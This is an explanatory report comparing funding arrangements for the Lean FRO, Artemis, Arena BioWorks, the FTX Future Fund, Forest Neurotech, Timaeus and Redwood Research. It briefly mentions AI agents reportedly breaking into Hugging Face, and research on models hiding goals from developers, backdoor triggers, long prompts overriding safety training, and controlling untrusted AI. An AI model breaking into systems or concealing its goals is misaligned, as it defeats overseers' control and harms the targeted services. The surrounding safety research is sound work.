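De Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded the FRO under Convergent Research. In its launch statement of 25 July 2023, the FRO set itself a five-year mission to make Lean self-sustaining and thanked three philanthropic backers: Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Richard Merkin (Lean FRO, 2023). Its *About* page also lists Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, as a backer. De Moura is chief architect and also works for AWS.

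The Lean FRO's goal was much looser than E11 Bio's goal of cutting costs a hundredfold. In its Year 1 roadmap, the Lean FRO promised improvements in "scalability, usability, documentation, and proof automation". It also planned to become a foundation like those behind the open-source projects Rust and Linux. Convergent Research's *Lean FRO* page lists some more concrete targets, including the ability to handle million-line proofs.

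Lean was also ten years old in 2023, with a working product and an active community, so its donors took much less risk than a funder who promises five years of funding to an alignment team that has never worked together.

A later gift allows a rough estimate of the FRO's costs. In July 2025, Gerko gave it $5 million for better user tools. *The State of Lean* (De Moura, 2026) describes this as a three-year initiative with five engineers. If the gift covers only that team, each engineer costs about $333,000 a year, close to the $350,000 at the middle of Marblestone and Gamick's ranges for FROs. At that rate, the FRO's 20 engineers would cost about $6.7 million a year. Since the team grew to that size gradually, the five years should come to a little under $30 million.

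### What the FRO planned and what it delivered

In its first year the FRO hired eleven people, merged 1,545 sets of code changes and closed 406 reported issues. Its review of that year also reports on the five measures the FRO had chosen at the start. Monthly active users rose 49%, the number of software packages 372% and the number of courses taught with Lean 89%. The time to check a million lines of Lean proved harder to reduce. The FRO could not reliably calculate the fifth measure, the "overhead factor" (the length of a proof in Lean divided by its length in ordinary prose), so it began looking for a replacement.

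The three measures that improved track how many people use Lean, and the FRO was not the only cause of that growth. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which brought Lean a great deal of press. The two troublesome measures tested the FRO's engineering more directly. The review acknowledges other shortfalls, including an unfinished reference manual and slow responses to new users.

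The Lean FRO did better against its own plan in its second year. Its Year 2 roadmap listed a new tactic called grind and, if staff had time, a new code generator, which turns Lean programs into code a computer can run. Both were in place by August 2025. De Moura reports that engineers also cut the memory needed to open all of Mathlib from 6 to 3 gigabytes, and reduced the work of building it by between 2% and 10% in each of six releases. The largest of those reductions was 9.7%, of which 8.1 percentage points came from a single outside contributor, Jovan Gerbscheid.

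The FRO merged about 4,000 sets of changes in 2025, more than twice its first-year total. By May 2026 it had put out 29 releases, and users had installed Lean's editor extension more than 250,000 times.

The Lean FRO had more delays in its third year. Its Year 3 roadmap ran to July 2026, and its next roadmap, published that August, describes where the work stood afterwards.

| Promised by July 2026 | Position in August 2026 |
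|---|---|
| Automatic code formatter | Still to ship |
| Release candidate for version 1.0 of the standard library | Basic parts due to be "close to stabilization" by February 2027 |
| New notation for writing and verifying programs | Still to complete |
| Compiler support for faster memory use | At the design stage, with coding to start in 2027 |
| Authoring tool that makes both PDFs and web pages | Working, with reliability still to improve |
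| Version of Lean that runs in a web browser | In testing with outside users |

Gerko funded the work in the last two rows. That team had its own money and purpose, while the compiler and library engineers also had to deal with urgent problems elsewhere in Lean. This may help explain the difference.

### Who did what in the mathematics of 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, nearly eight times as long as Mathlib had been in May. Nobody could have read it in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified it as correct by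 the next day.

The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how the proof was checked. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. Dozens of people then compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools compared the theorem it proved with Mathlib's statement, in case the code had proved something that only resembled the hypothesis. Several checkers, written by different programmers in different languages, also accepted the proof itself.

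Most of this work happened outside the FRO. Two university mathematicians, Loeffler and Stoll (2025), wrote the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, and the European Research Council supported Loeffler. Alpöge and Claude produced the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran extensive checks with an AI coding tool. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that nanoda, a checker independent of the FRO, accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

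The FRO contributed the Lean language, its official kernel, and con-leche, a second proof checker that comes with a proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. The FRO also endorsed the communities' statement.

AI companies also did most of the year's other well-known Lean work. Google DeepMind's system solved nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Anthropic produced a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

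AI companies would probably have used Lean without an FRO. The language already existed, and volunteers finished moving Mathlib to the current version of Lean in the month the FRO began. The FRO seems to have helped Lean handle larger projects. Alpöge's proof was about 17 million lines long, compared with Convergent's target of one million and the Year 2 roadmap's goal of 10 million for Mathlib's growth. The engineers' work on memory, and on splitting the checking across many processors, must have made a library of that size easier to work with, though nobody has measured by how much.

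### A fixed mission and a changing plan

After three yearly roadmaps, the FRO published one in August 2026 that covers only September to February, because AI progress means the field is "changing too quickly to commit to a plan a year ahead".

The FRO also declines to build a debugger, a tool for stepping through a program to find mistakes, though users often ask for one. AI agents are already very good at isolating bugs and proposing fixes, and the FRO expects a debugger to matter less every month, so it would rather have its few compiler engineers work on other things. It is turning lean-beam, the software through which AI agents work with Lean, into a finished product, and making Lean's tactics and error messages as useful to agents as to people.

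The FRO now runs AI projects of its own as well. In the Year 2 roadmap it had mostly planned to supply data and support to outside AI groups. Two years later it had three projects:

- **Tau Ceti** is a library of mathematics for which mathematicians choose the targets, AI agents write the proofs, and AI reviewers judge each addition against public criteria.
- **Hex** is a set of algebra programs for which people write the specifications and agents write both the code and the proofs.
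- **Palomar** is a public register of results that Lean has checked, with the exact statement of each.

The fastest change concerned trust in Lean's proof checking. In July 2026, researchers found two bugs in the kernel that a malicious program could use to make it accept a false theorem. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol helped find one of them, according to the release notes (Lean, 2026). The FRO fixed both within the month and, in its notes on the second (Lean, 2026), promised to invest in more independent checkers. It released con-leche that autumn, in time for the Riemann proof. A 2023 plan could hardly have included this work, since few people then expected to need protection from millions of lines of machine-written proof.

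The mission hardly changed through all this. The About page still lists scalability, usability, documentation and proof automation, almost word for word as in 2023. A mission that broad is easy to keep, and the FRO didn't have to renegotiate its purpose whenever AI improved. If the donors had paid for a narrower goal, such as a fivefold cut in the overhead factor, the FRO might have spent years making proofs shorter for human authors just as AI agents began writing them.

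Payment by milestone could also have caused trouble. At the end of July 2026, a funder using NSF's X-Labs terms would have found four of the six deliverables in the table late, and might have withheld money less than four months before Lean's biggest success. But people who had waited for a stable standard library might have wanted someone to press the FRO harder, and there is little sign that its donors did.

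The FRO grew strongly enough that it would probably have won annual renewals too, so its success doesn't show that it needed a five-year mission. It was also lucky that AI progress made its product more valuable. The same progress could make an alignment team's mission obsolete if the team's method works only on today's models, and changing the roadmap wouldn't help.

### August 2028

In the December 2025 slides *The State of Lean*, de Moura (2025) wrote that the FRO "must reach self-sustainability in August 2028 and become the Lean Foundation". Becoming a foundation is the ".org" ending in Convergent's scheme.

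Since 2025, the FRO has found several new sources of money, some of them companies that use Lean. The first was Gerko's $5 million. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko* explains that another $5 million went to a separate Mathlib Initiative. In February 2026, Harmonic, a start-up whose AI uses Lean to check its answers, gave $300,000. Harmonic's *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO* calls this the beginning of a partnership. In July, Amazon gave what Computer Weekly describes as substantial, long-term support and the largest single donation in the FRO's history, so it must exceed Gerko's $5 million. The Lean home page also records more support from XTX Markets that autumn.

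All of this money is still donated. The FRO has to give Lean away, because outsiders trust a proof more easily when they can inspect the tools that checked it. This openness made Lean suitable for an FRO, but it also makes Lean hard to fund after the FRO ends, because a firm can build a business on Lean without paying for it.

The foundations that de Moura's team wants to copy deal with this by collecting regular contributions from large companies. At $6.7 million a year, the FRO would need 22 gifts the size of Harmonic's every year, or a few large companies willing to pay millions. Amazon's support makes the second route look realistic. AWS, Google and Microsoft all use Lean in their software, and the cost would be trivial to any of them. The FRO would most likely become a foundation that depends on a handful of such companies, and it would be self-sustaining only while they kept paying.

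Amazon would then have unusual influence, as both the largest donor and the employer of the chief architect. It could steer engineers towards the software verification that AWS needs and away from mathematicians' requests. It could not easily get Lean to accept a false proof, since anyone can run an independent checker. In May, de Moura described the FRO as "controlled by no single company", and it will probably take several companies with similar influence to keep that true.

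The August 2028 deadline is 20 months away, but it will affect the staff well before then. Engineers who know Lean well are attractive to the AI companies that now depend on it. Like the biologists whose labs had a single grant, some may leave if they don't know whether their jobs will continue, so the FRO needs firm commitments for the foundation by around late 2027.

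## Forest Neurotech, Artemis, Arena BioWorks and the FTX Future Fund: how committed funding ends

The Lean FRO has had more than three years of steady support, and its next serious funding problem comes in 2028. Three other projects associated with large sums of money ended within two years of starting. Artemis, a planned FRO for animal research, closed in December 2025. Arena BioWorks, a biomedical institute, closed the same year. The FTX Future Fund, which backed AI safety groups, collapsed in November 2022. Forest Neurotech, an FRO for brain interfaces, still exists, but all three of its founders have started companies.

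### Four kinds of commitment

A headline of "$6 million over four years" for the hypothetical team of six could refer to four quite different arrangements.

| Form of commitment | In the bank on day one | What the rest depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Cash up front | $6 million | Nothing, unless someone can reclaim it |
| Signed multi-year pledge | $1.5 million | The funder staying solvent and keeping to the contract |
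| Conditional pledge | $1.5 million | The same, and the team passing a review or meeting milestones |
| Announcement | Possibly nothing | The funder still wanting to pay |

Cash or a signed pledge gives the team four years of runway, but a conditional pledge gives it only one year, because nobody can promise salaries from money that depends on a review. Funding that has only been announced may not provide any runway.

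Real agreements often mix these forms. Forest Neurotech signed a five-year agreement, nominally worth $20 million, with Butterfly Network, which makes ultrasound chips. According to AuntMinnie's *Butterfly Network enters agreement with Forest Neurotech*, Butterfly received $3.5 million on signing. The remaining $16.5 million was to come from annual licence fees, chip purchases, services and milestone payments, so much of it depended on how far the project got.

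### Artemis and the search for a funder

Artemis was meant to be a $35 million FRO that would develop better animal models for studying human disease, as alternatives to mice. Its founder, who writes on Substack as alexaraki, started the project in 2024 and shut it down in December 2025. The $35 million seems to have been a target. In *What I did wrong with Artemis*, the founder names no donor and describes a long search for one who was "perfectly aligned", so Artemis probably never raised a large sum. Because the team failed to get committed funding, the case offers no evidence about how teams fare once they have such funding.

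The founder mainly blames the small number of potential funders. An FRO's funder must have more than $1 billion in liquid wealth, be giving it away now, and understand the science or want to. By alexaraki's estimate, fewer than ten people in the world usually meet all three conditions for any one project, and a founder may not be able to reach them.

Convergent Research's own figures make this plausible. Since 2021, it has secured almost $400 million from more than 30 individuals and institutions to launch almost a dozen FROs. That is roughly $35 million each, the amount Artemis wanted, and about three funders per FRO if each funder backed only one. The funders are also spread across fields as different as brain mapping and ocean chemistry. But those teams did find the money, with an incubator to introduce them to donors. Artemis's founder worked alone and strongly advises others against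 it.

Sam Rodriques, who helped invent the FRO, sees the same weakness in philanthropy. In *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, an interview from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), he calls the matching of projects with philanthropists "somewhat ad hoc". He argues that government agencies could instead run open calls with money already set aside, so that founders would know the timetable and the rules.

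Part of Artemis's trouble was its pitch. The founder led with technical detail, but thinks philanthropists want to hear first how a project would change the world. The founder also thinks they do only 10–20% of their own technical checking, compared with about half for venture capitalists. The subject was also out of fashion while donors were excited about AI. More fundamentally, Artemis may have picked the wrong problem or the wrong solution, as mentors from government research agencies suggested.

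An alignment team would benefit from donors' current interest in AI. Neurotech Futures' *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier* (2026) summarizes an essay by Nan Ransohoff, who expects high company valuations and stock-market listings to bring $37–100 billion a year into philanthropy. Many of the new donors hold strong views about advanced AI and want to act within months. They are much more likely to understand an alignment project than a replacement for the laboratory mouse. But donors in such a hurry may not want to pay for a result due in year five.

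### Arena BioWorks and its investors

Arena BioWorks had the money that Artemis lacked. It opened in January 2024 with $500 million from five billionaires, according to Fierce Biotech's *Billionaire-backed Arena BioWorks shutters less than 2 years after launch* (2025). They included the computer executive Michael Dell, and BioSpace's *Arena BioWorks Folds Less Than Two Years After Launch, Blames ‘Policy Uncertainty’* (2025) also names the private-equity investor Steve Pagliuca and the venture capitalist Jim Breyer. Arena offered scientists an alternative to university research. It would fund their work on the causes of disease and form companies to turn their discoveries into drugs. This broad brief made it more like a block-funded institute than an FRO.

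In August 2025 Arena laid off 22 people, about 30% of its staff, and cut back its work on cell and gene therapies. Later that year a board representing the founding investors voted unanimously to close it, and about 50 more people lost their jobs. In a statement, the investors blamed policy uncertainty and "weak funding" across the industry.

Weak funding is a surprising reason for Arena to close, given its $500 million in backing. The layoffs imply that it had about 73 staff in August 2025. Even at $1 million per person per year, nearly three times the FRO average, two years would have cost less than $150 million. So the investors either had not paid in most of the money or decided not to spend it. Most likely, Arena's companies would have needed other investors, and as biotech investment became scarce, the billionaires backing Arena could no longer expect to make a return the way they had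 planned.

Marblestone and Gamick prefer an FRO to have several funders who share its goal. Arena had five, but they all left together because they were worried about the same market. Having several donors protects a team only if they have different reasons to stop funding it. An alignment group with three funders would be less secure than it looked if all three had made their money in the same industry or took advice from the same person.

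When Arena closed, its investors promised staff "generous severance agreements". Its scientists planned to keep working on the most promising medicines, though BioSpace found it unclear who would pay for this work. A smaller non-profit might have nothing left for severance unless its funder had set the money aside at the start.

### Promised and paid grants from the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund was the grant-making body of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried. It opened in February 2022 and earmarked $30 million for AI safety. Counting both grants and investments, FTX and its executives gave or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organizations. Of that, $500 million went to the AI company Anthropic, leaving about $30 million for all the others.

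FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the Future Fund's staff resigned that day. The collapse left researchers at leading universities without money the fund had promised them, while others tried to repay their grants before anyone could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's (2023) summary of a Reuters report. One Cambridge PhD student told Reuters that the missing money had forced him to leave his course, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*. A jury convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud a year after the collapse.

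Grantees that had already received their money could also lose it. US bankruptcy law lets a failed company try to recover certain payments made in the 90 days before its filing, which for FTX meant since mid-August 2022. Another kind of claim is harder to prove but reaches back two years, which covered every payment the Future Fund had made. In February 2023, FTX's new managers told recipients of its payments to return the money by the end of the month.

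The FTX estate collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing anyone. They paid at most about $1.4 million each on average, close to the hypothetical team's first-year grant. The estate's lawyers pursued the largest donations first and decided that the smallest would cost more to recover than they were worth, though some people with grants under $50,000 also received letters. Cointelegraph reported in *FTX probes $6.5M in payments to AI safety group amid clawback crusade* that the estate also looked into $6.5 million that FTX had given to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit.

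If the team of six had received its $1.5 million from the Future Fund at the start of June 2022 and spent $125,000 a month, it would have had about $810,000 left by mid-November. A demand to return the full grant would have bankrupted it. A careful board would have stopped hiring, and perhaps stopped spending, without knowing whether a demand would come. The estate's deadline for bringing new claims was in November 2024, so a grantee the lawyers never contacted could have worried for two years.

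Fraud on this scale is rare, and not every grant should be designed around it. A more common risk is that a donor's wealth depends on one company. The philanthropy Ransohoff expects would come largely from AI valuations and stock-market listings, and a pledge backed by shares is worth less if their price falls. An alignment group can protect itself by asking such a donor to sell enough shares at the start to cover the whole pledge, or to place the money with an independent foundation. Solvent funders can also change their minds, as ARIA did when it cancelled an £18 million grant for a new AI safety organization.

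### Forest Neurotech and the companies that followed

Forest Neurotech received its funding and built its device. Sumner Norman, Tyson Aflalo and Will Biederman founded it in 2023 to image and stimulate the whole brain with ultrasound. Most brain interfaces record electrical signals through electrodes placed in or near the brain, and each covers only a small area. Ultrasound can reach much deeper and detects changes in blood flow, an indirect sign of which neurons are active.

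Convergent Research announced that Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, had committed $14 million to Forest. Other donors included the investor Ken Griffin's philanthropic arm. Within three years, Forest had a miniaturized device in an early safety trial in the UK, with a grant from ARIA. Neurotech Futures describes that pace as unprecedented for a medical device.

Norman came to think a start-up could take the technology further. Around September 2024 a Core Memory journalist introduced him to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was looking for a better brain interface (*OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*). In January 2026 Altman, Norman, Aflalo and three others launched Merge Labs. It had raised $252 million from OpenAI and others, 18 times Schmidt's commitment to Forest, and Neurotech Futures puts its valuation at $850 million.

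WIRED's *OpenAI Invests in Sam Altman’s New Brain-Tech Startup Merge Labs* describes Merge as a spin-off of Forest and reports that Forest will continue as a non-profit and collaborate with it. Merge also wants to put proteins into neurons to make their activity easier to detect with ultrasound, an idea that comes mainly from Mikhail Shapiro's lab at Caltech. In October 2026 Forest's third founder, Biederman, launched a separate company, Bridge Neurotech, with $13.5 million. It plans a wearable device that reads the brain through the skull, which makes it a competitor of Merge. *‘The pieces are finally in place’: Bridge Neurotech raises $13.5M* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Bridge will license chips from Butterfly, Forest's former supplier.

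The press coverage of Merge's launch does not report whether Forest or Convergent received shares, what Merge may do with Forest's designs and data, or whether Merge paid for them. At Merge's launch valuation, a 1% stake would have been worth $8.5 million, more than half of what Schmidt committed, and Convergent could have spent it on another FRO.

Forest's promised public goods are also hard to find. Convergent Research's web page *Forest Neurotech* lists data standards, better algorithms, privacy safeguards and a "toolbox" for neuroscientists and doctors. The page still describes sharing the toolbox as a plan, and neither WIRED nor Core Memory mentions a release. E11 Bio, by contrast, began publishing its brain-mapping data and opening up its tools in 2025. Forest's clearest results so far are a device that researchers are testing in people and two companies whose founders learned from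 building it.

Convergent counts this as a success because Forest's work attracted investment on a scale no donor would have matched. Convergent always allowed for ".com" endings like this one, and patients may well benefit. But the argument for FROs was that companies would not supply tools for everybody, so a donor who paid for shared tools might reasonably be disappointed if the main result is two private products. Even alexaraki, who calls Forest's exit "incredible", could not see what the exit paths were for every FRO.

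Something similar could happen in alignment. Marblestone and Gamick found hiring good people easier than they had feared, but say that FROs have to work hard to compete with large technology companies for some senior jobs. If an alignment FRO built a reliable way to detect deception in AI models, an AI company would probably try to hire its founders. That might get the method into use quickly at that company but leave outsiders and rival companies with no one to maintain it.

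A five-year budget cannot stop people from leaving, but funders could reduce the damage by requiring the team to release and document its tools every few months. The field would then lose some expertise when someone left, but little else. Rodriques gives FRO founders similar advice for a different reason. He told FAS that many think secure money lets them "put their heads down". He strongly disagrees, because publishing early and talking to funders bring in criticism while a team can still use it.

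### Milestones and the Artemis complaint

The Artemis founder also blames the terms on which FROs raise money. Founders often have to tie a large sum to milestones set in advance, which makes it hard to change the details while keeping the vision. Start-ups are expected to change direction several times, but in alexaraki's view philanthropy does not yet give FROs the same freedom.

Convergent has come to agree with much of this, so it gave up the DARPA-style targets in its early proposals. Marblestone and Gamick found it hard to forecast the right targets years ahead, and they think teams learn most from things that go wrong. Start-up metrics did not fit either, because a team building a shared scientific tool may have no revenue and no next funding round.

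Convergent now advises teams to set a fixed overall aim, which it calls a North Star, and targets for the project's effect on its field. It also recommends intermediate milestones, to judge whether an approach is working or the team should try another, and go/no-go points, which test the premise of the whole project and can justify abandoning it early. Teams should also set quarterly goals for routine tasks, such as getting a new lab manager started. The Lean FRO made a similar change when it switched from yearly to six-month roadmaps.

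Suppose an alignment FRO wants to build a test that reveals whether a model is hiding a goal from its developers. A DARPA-style contract might require 90% accuracy on a named model by month 24, but the developer may have retired that model by then. Under Convergent's newer approach, the fixed aim would be a test that several AI companies use. An intermediate target might be to find goals that researchers had planted in a small model, and the team could replace this target with a harder one as models improved. The go/no-go decision in month 18 might depend on whether the test works any better than simply questioning the model. If it doesn't, the team should probably stop, even if it has met all its intermediate targets.

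This is a good answer to the founder's complaint for an FRO that already has its money, especially if Convergent can explain a change of plan to several donors who want different things. It is weaker for a founder still trying to raise $35 million. Donors will want to know what their money will buy, and Marblestone tells new founders to be "as concrete as possible" about what they will build and warns them against proposing merely to solve a general area. So a founder still has to commit to a specific product early and gets flexibility later.

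Looser milestones probably would not have saved Artemis. Alexaraki admits being unwilling to compromise on the details and suggests that an FRO may have been the wrong form for the project. The more important cause seems to be the shortage of billionaires interested in animal models, which Convergent's changes to milestones do not address.

A cheap first stage would have helped Artemis more. In April 2026, Convergent launched its first two British FROs, Meridial and Echo Labs, through its partnership with ARIA (2026). Both began in a residency where five teams developed their plans, so an interested funder was involved before anyone tried to raise a full budget. The Artemis founder worked for more than a year without that early involvement, concluded in October 2025 that the project would not work, and needed another month or two to close it. A founder could set a go/no-go point for fundraising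 as well as for science, and agree to stop if no donor has made a serious offer within, say, nine months.

Go/no-go points can bring back the insecurity of annual grants if the funder holds the money and decides whether the team has passed. A researcher who joins the hypothetical deception project can then count on only 18 months of pay, even if the grant is nominally longer. In Manso's theory, researchers try risky methods more readily when they won't lose their jobs over an early failure, so it matters what happens to the team after a "no". Rodriques thinks it is fine for an FRO's mission to need three projects instead of one. If the funder has already paid the full budget, a team whose first idea fails could spend a few months looking for another way to reach the same aim, and return the remaining money if it finds none.

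## Timaeus, Redwood Research and FAR.AI: alignment groups that grew on renewable grants

Artemis failed to raise an FRO's budget, but most alignment groups never ask for one. They start on a small grant, produce results and apply for more. Timaeus began this way in 2023, with a $142,000 grant for a six-month test of one idea. Redwood Research got far more, over $20 million in its first two years, before it had settled on a research plan. FAR.AI, founded in 2022, worked for about three years before a funder promised it $28.7 million for the next three.

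### Timaeus and a six-month test

Timaeus applies singular learning theory to neural networks. This branch of statistics, founded by Sumio Watanabe, uses the geometry of a model's internal settings, many of which produce the same behaviour, to explain what the model learns.

Timaeus's four founders, including Jesse Hoogland and the mathematician Daniel Murfet, suspected that a neural network builds its internal structure in sudden steps during training, much as water freezes at a particular temperature. Detecting these steps might let them catch a dangerous ability or goal as it formed, but nobody knew how common the steps were. In 2023 they posted a proposal on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly. They had no other money, and asked for six months' funding to find out "whether developmental interpretability has legs".

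Timaeus launched that October with the $142,000. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who also advised the group, was one of the grant's four main backers. By February 2024 Timaeus had six people. Working with Murfet's group at the University of Melbourne, they had estimated the local learning coefficient, which measures how far a network's weights can shift before its behaviour changes, in networks with up to 100 million parameters. They had also found hidden stages in the training of a small language model, released a software package and held a conference in Oxford. The grant funded a little less than all of this work, because the team had finished most of the work on its first two papers before the launch.

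The answer to the six-month question was a qualified yes. Very small models did change in sudden steps. Larger ones passed through stages that the group could identify using the theory, but the stages weren't necessarily quick, and the group began calling them "developmental stages" instead. The founders concluded that their approach was viable. A sceptic could reply that they had loosened the claim to fit the results, and a team that needs another grant has an incentive to interpret mixed results generously.

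Timaeus' backers did not evaluate it very closely. In mid-2024 it requested $670,000 over eight months in *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and informally advised Timaeus, supported the request. He wrote that there had been no time for an in-depth evaluation, and expressed some scepticism about theories of this kind. The case for funding Timaeus was that it had quickly built a strong team that would probably notice a dead end and move on. Judging the team this way is reasonable for a small grant, but it relies on knowing the people.

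| When | Money | Source | What it covered | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | $142,000 | Manifund | Six-month test | 4 |
| Mid-2024 | $800,000 in total since October 2023 | Manifund and three other funders | Costs until 1 January 2025 | 6.5 |
| After the mid-2024 request | $80,680 of the $670,000 requested | Manifund donors | Part of an eight-month plan | 6.5 |
| January 2025 | $1,557,000 in two grants | Open Philanthropy | Operating expenses | 8 |

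The last row comes from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of independent AI safety research. The date comes from Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*, a copy of the funder's records.

Timaeus received money from at least five funders in its first fifteen months. It had about eight months of runway in February 2024 and six in the middle of that year. At launch, the founders had hoped to raise $1–5 million by the end of June 2024, but they reached that range more than half a year late.

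The founders' main complaint about this period was low pay. In February 2024 they wrote that they were paying well below the usual rates in AI safety, and that "long-term this will lead to us losing out on excellent researchers". The $800,000 had to support about six people for about fourteen months, or roughly $115,000 per person per year including all costs, less than half the $250,000 assumed for the hypothetical team of six. Even after Open Philanthropy's grants, Timaeus advertised salaries of $70,000 to $140,000. Redwood, according to its critics, was paying junior and mid-level engineers $150,000 to $250,000 two years earlier.

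The shortfall also affected the research. Timaeus received 12% of what it had asked for in mid-2024, and Hoogland's closing report of August 2026 describes what became of the four projects it had proposed. The group never attempted one, a study of how a very long prompt can override a model's safety training. It did not build its proposed detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, but someone else independently built one with a closely related technique. The third became a position paper, and its ideas fed into later work. The fourth aimed to tell whether a model had memorized a test or understood the material. Timaeus worked on it with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) but never published it, partly because other researchers had reached some of the key ideas first.

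Hoogland blames both the missing money and "inevitable changes in priorities", and the second seems at least as important. Full funding would have covered only eight months, and the plan would probably have changed in that time anyway. Under a three-year contract for those four projects, Timaeus would have spent part of 2026 on a test that no longer seemed worth finishing. The closing report came more than a year after the funded work stopped, a delay that a larger funder would probably not have accepted.

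Renewals may also have pulled Timaeus towards nearer-term work. In February 2024 it described two new lines of theory as ambitious programmes that would take several years. Its funding request a few months later concentrated on "immediate, real-world safety concerns". By early 2025, when it reviewed the previous year, it was working with UK AISI on two applied questions, including how far a thief could compress a stolen model. The founders had said from the start that they were impatient to connect their theory to alignment, so they may have made the same choice with five years of funding. But with six months of funding left, even a patient group would have had good reason to make it.

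By the time of that review, Timaeus had eight staff and about $2.5 million for 2025, more than 17 times its first grant of $142,000. It later merged into Resolution, a larger alignment organization. The first grant was excellent value as a test, since it gave later funders something to judge for less than the cost of one Redwood engineer. The funding in the months that followed is harder to defend, because six people now depended on the work and the first results were in, but the founders still relied on a series of small grants.

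### Redwood Research's early millions

When Redwood Research introduced itself in October 2021, it was a Berkeley lab with ten staff, led by Nate Thomas and Buck Shlegeris. It hoped to do "applied" alignment research on real models. Open Philanthropy provided most of Redwood's money, and Holden Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, sat on Redwood's board.

| When | Grant | Stated length | Team around then |
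|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $9.42 million in four grants | None | 10 staff |
| August 2022 | $10.7 million | 18 months | Up to 15 researchers at its peak |
| June 2023 | $5.3 million | None | 10 researchers |
| November 2025 | $36.6 million | None | |

Open Philanthropy's grants to Redwood in 2021 and 2022, and the one that followed, were all general support, so Redwood could spend them as it liked. Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research — General Support (2023)* (2026) dates the last grant to June 2023. If the 2022 grant's 18-month term began in August 2022, the new money arrived about eight months before the old grant ran out. Redwood therefore avoided the late renewals that caused university labs to lose staff.

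Around a third of the funding paid for Constellation, a large shared office for AI safety groups. That left about $400,000 a month for research and operations under the 2022 grant. At that rate, Timaeus's first grant would have lasted Redwood less than two weeks.

Redwood first tried to train a model to almost never produce one particular kind of harmful output. The project fell well short of that goal, and Redwood moved on to studying how models work internally. It brought in 30 to 50 junior people on a temporary programme to apply its new methods, but by early 2023 it was moving away from that work too. Around ten people had left by then, some through layoffs.

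In March 2023 an anonymous group of critics posted an assessment of Redwood on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many people in AI safety read. They argued that Open Philanthropy had given an untested organization about $20 million and that its output was underwhelming for the money. They thought Redwood lacked experienced machine-learning researchers and had expanded projects before it was confident in them. They estimated that 25–30% of its spending had gone to this premature growth, and that it could have done research of the same quality and quantity for $4–8 million over two years. They also questioned whether Open Philanthropy could judge Redwood impartially, given the many ties between them.

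The critics guessed these figures, and their main comparison was weak. They cited two well-regarded papers, one mostly by two independent researchers and the other by two PhD students, as proof that small teams could match Redwood cheaply. The critics admitted to picking the best examples. For each such paper there are many small projects that produced little, and a fair comparison would include their cost.

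Thomas, replying as chief executive, nonetheless accepted much of the criticism. He wrote that the most important error was "trying to scale up too quickly", which strained inexperienced managers and gave some staff an unexpectedly bad time. This happened partly because Redwood had no clear statement of what kind of research it was trying to produce. He disagreed with the criticism of the work's quality, and said that Redwood had reviewed the literature and consulted experts before its first big project.

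Thomas also said that Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, both of Open Philanthropy, had raised concerns about Redwood's growth several times. He had worried that waiting for more clarity would slow Redwood's learning and deny people a chance to contribute. In Manso's theory, a funder who can see what a team is doing has less need to threaten not to renew its grant. Open Philanthropy could see about as much of Redwood's work as any funder could, and had a seat on its board, but Redwood still grew too fast. Seeing the problem didn't help much when Redwood already had the money to hire more people. Smaller first grants would have forced the pause that Open Philanthropy's staff were recommending.

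Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, thought the critics' method would make any ambitious programme look bad, because every failure seems obvious afterwards. He thought Redwood had picked a good problem but taken too long to see that its approaches were failing. It stopped a follow-up effort after several months, when he thought it should have known within one or two. His criticism is more useful than the critics' because a funder could act on it without discouraging difficult projects. Setting an early date to decide whether to continue would probably have helped Redwood more than choosing a less ambitious goal.

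Jobs at Redwood were also insecure, even though the organization was well funded. The critics reported trial periods of up to four months and dismissals with little warning. Later, after Redwood's first paper on how to use AI safely even when it cannot be trusted, Shlegeris and a colleague seriously considered closing the organization and joining AI companies. When employees asked how secure their jobs were, the honest answer, they later recalled, was "Not at all." On both occasions, people lost their jobs, or might have, because the leaders had changed their minds about the work, not because money was short, and a longer grant would not have prevented that.

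They decided to keep Redwood going. By September 2026, OpenAI had brought in Redwood and one other organization to investigate after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving awarded Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025. Even spread over five years, that would be slightly more per year than the 2022 grant.

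Redwood's history is better evidence for general support than for large first grants. If Open Philanthropy had tied its 2021 funding to milestones for Redwood's original project, the team would have had to renegotiate before dropping the project, and might have continued it for another year. But a team of about six with the same freedom could have learned as much at perhaps a third of the cost, with fewer people to let go.

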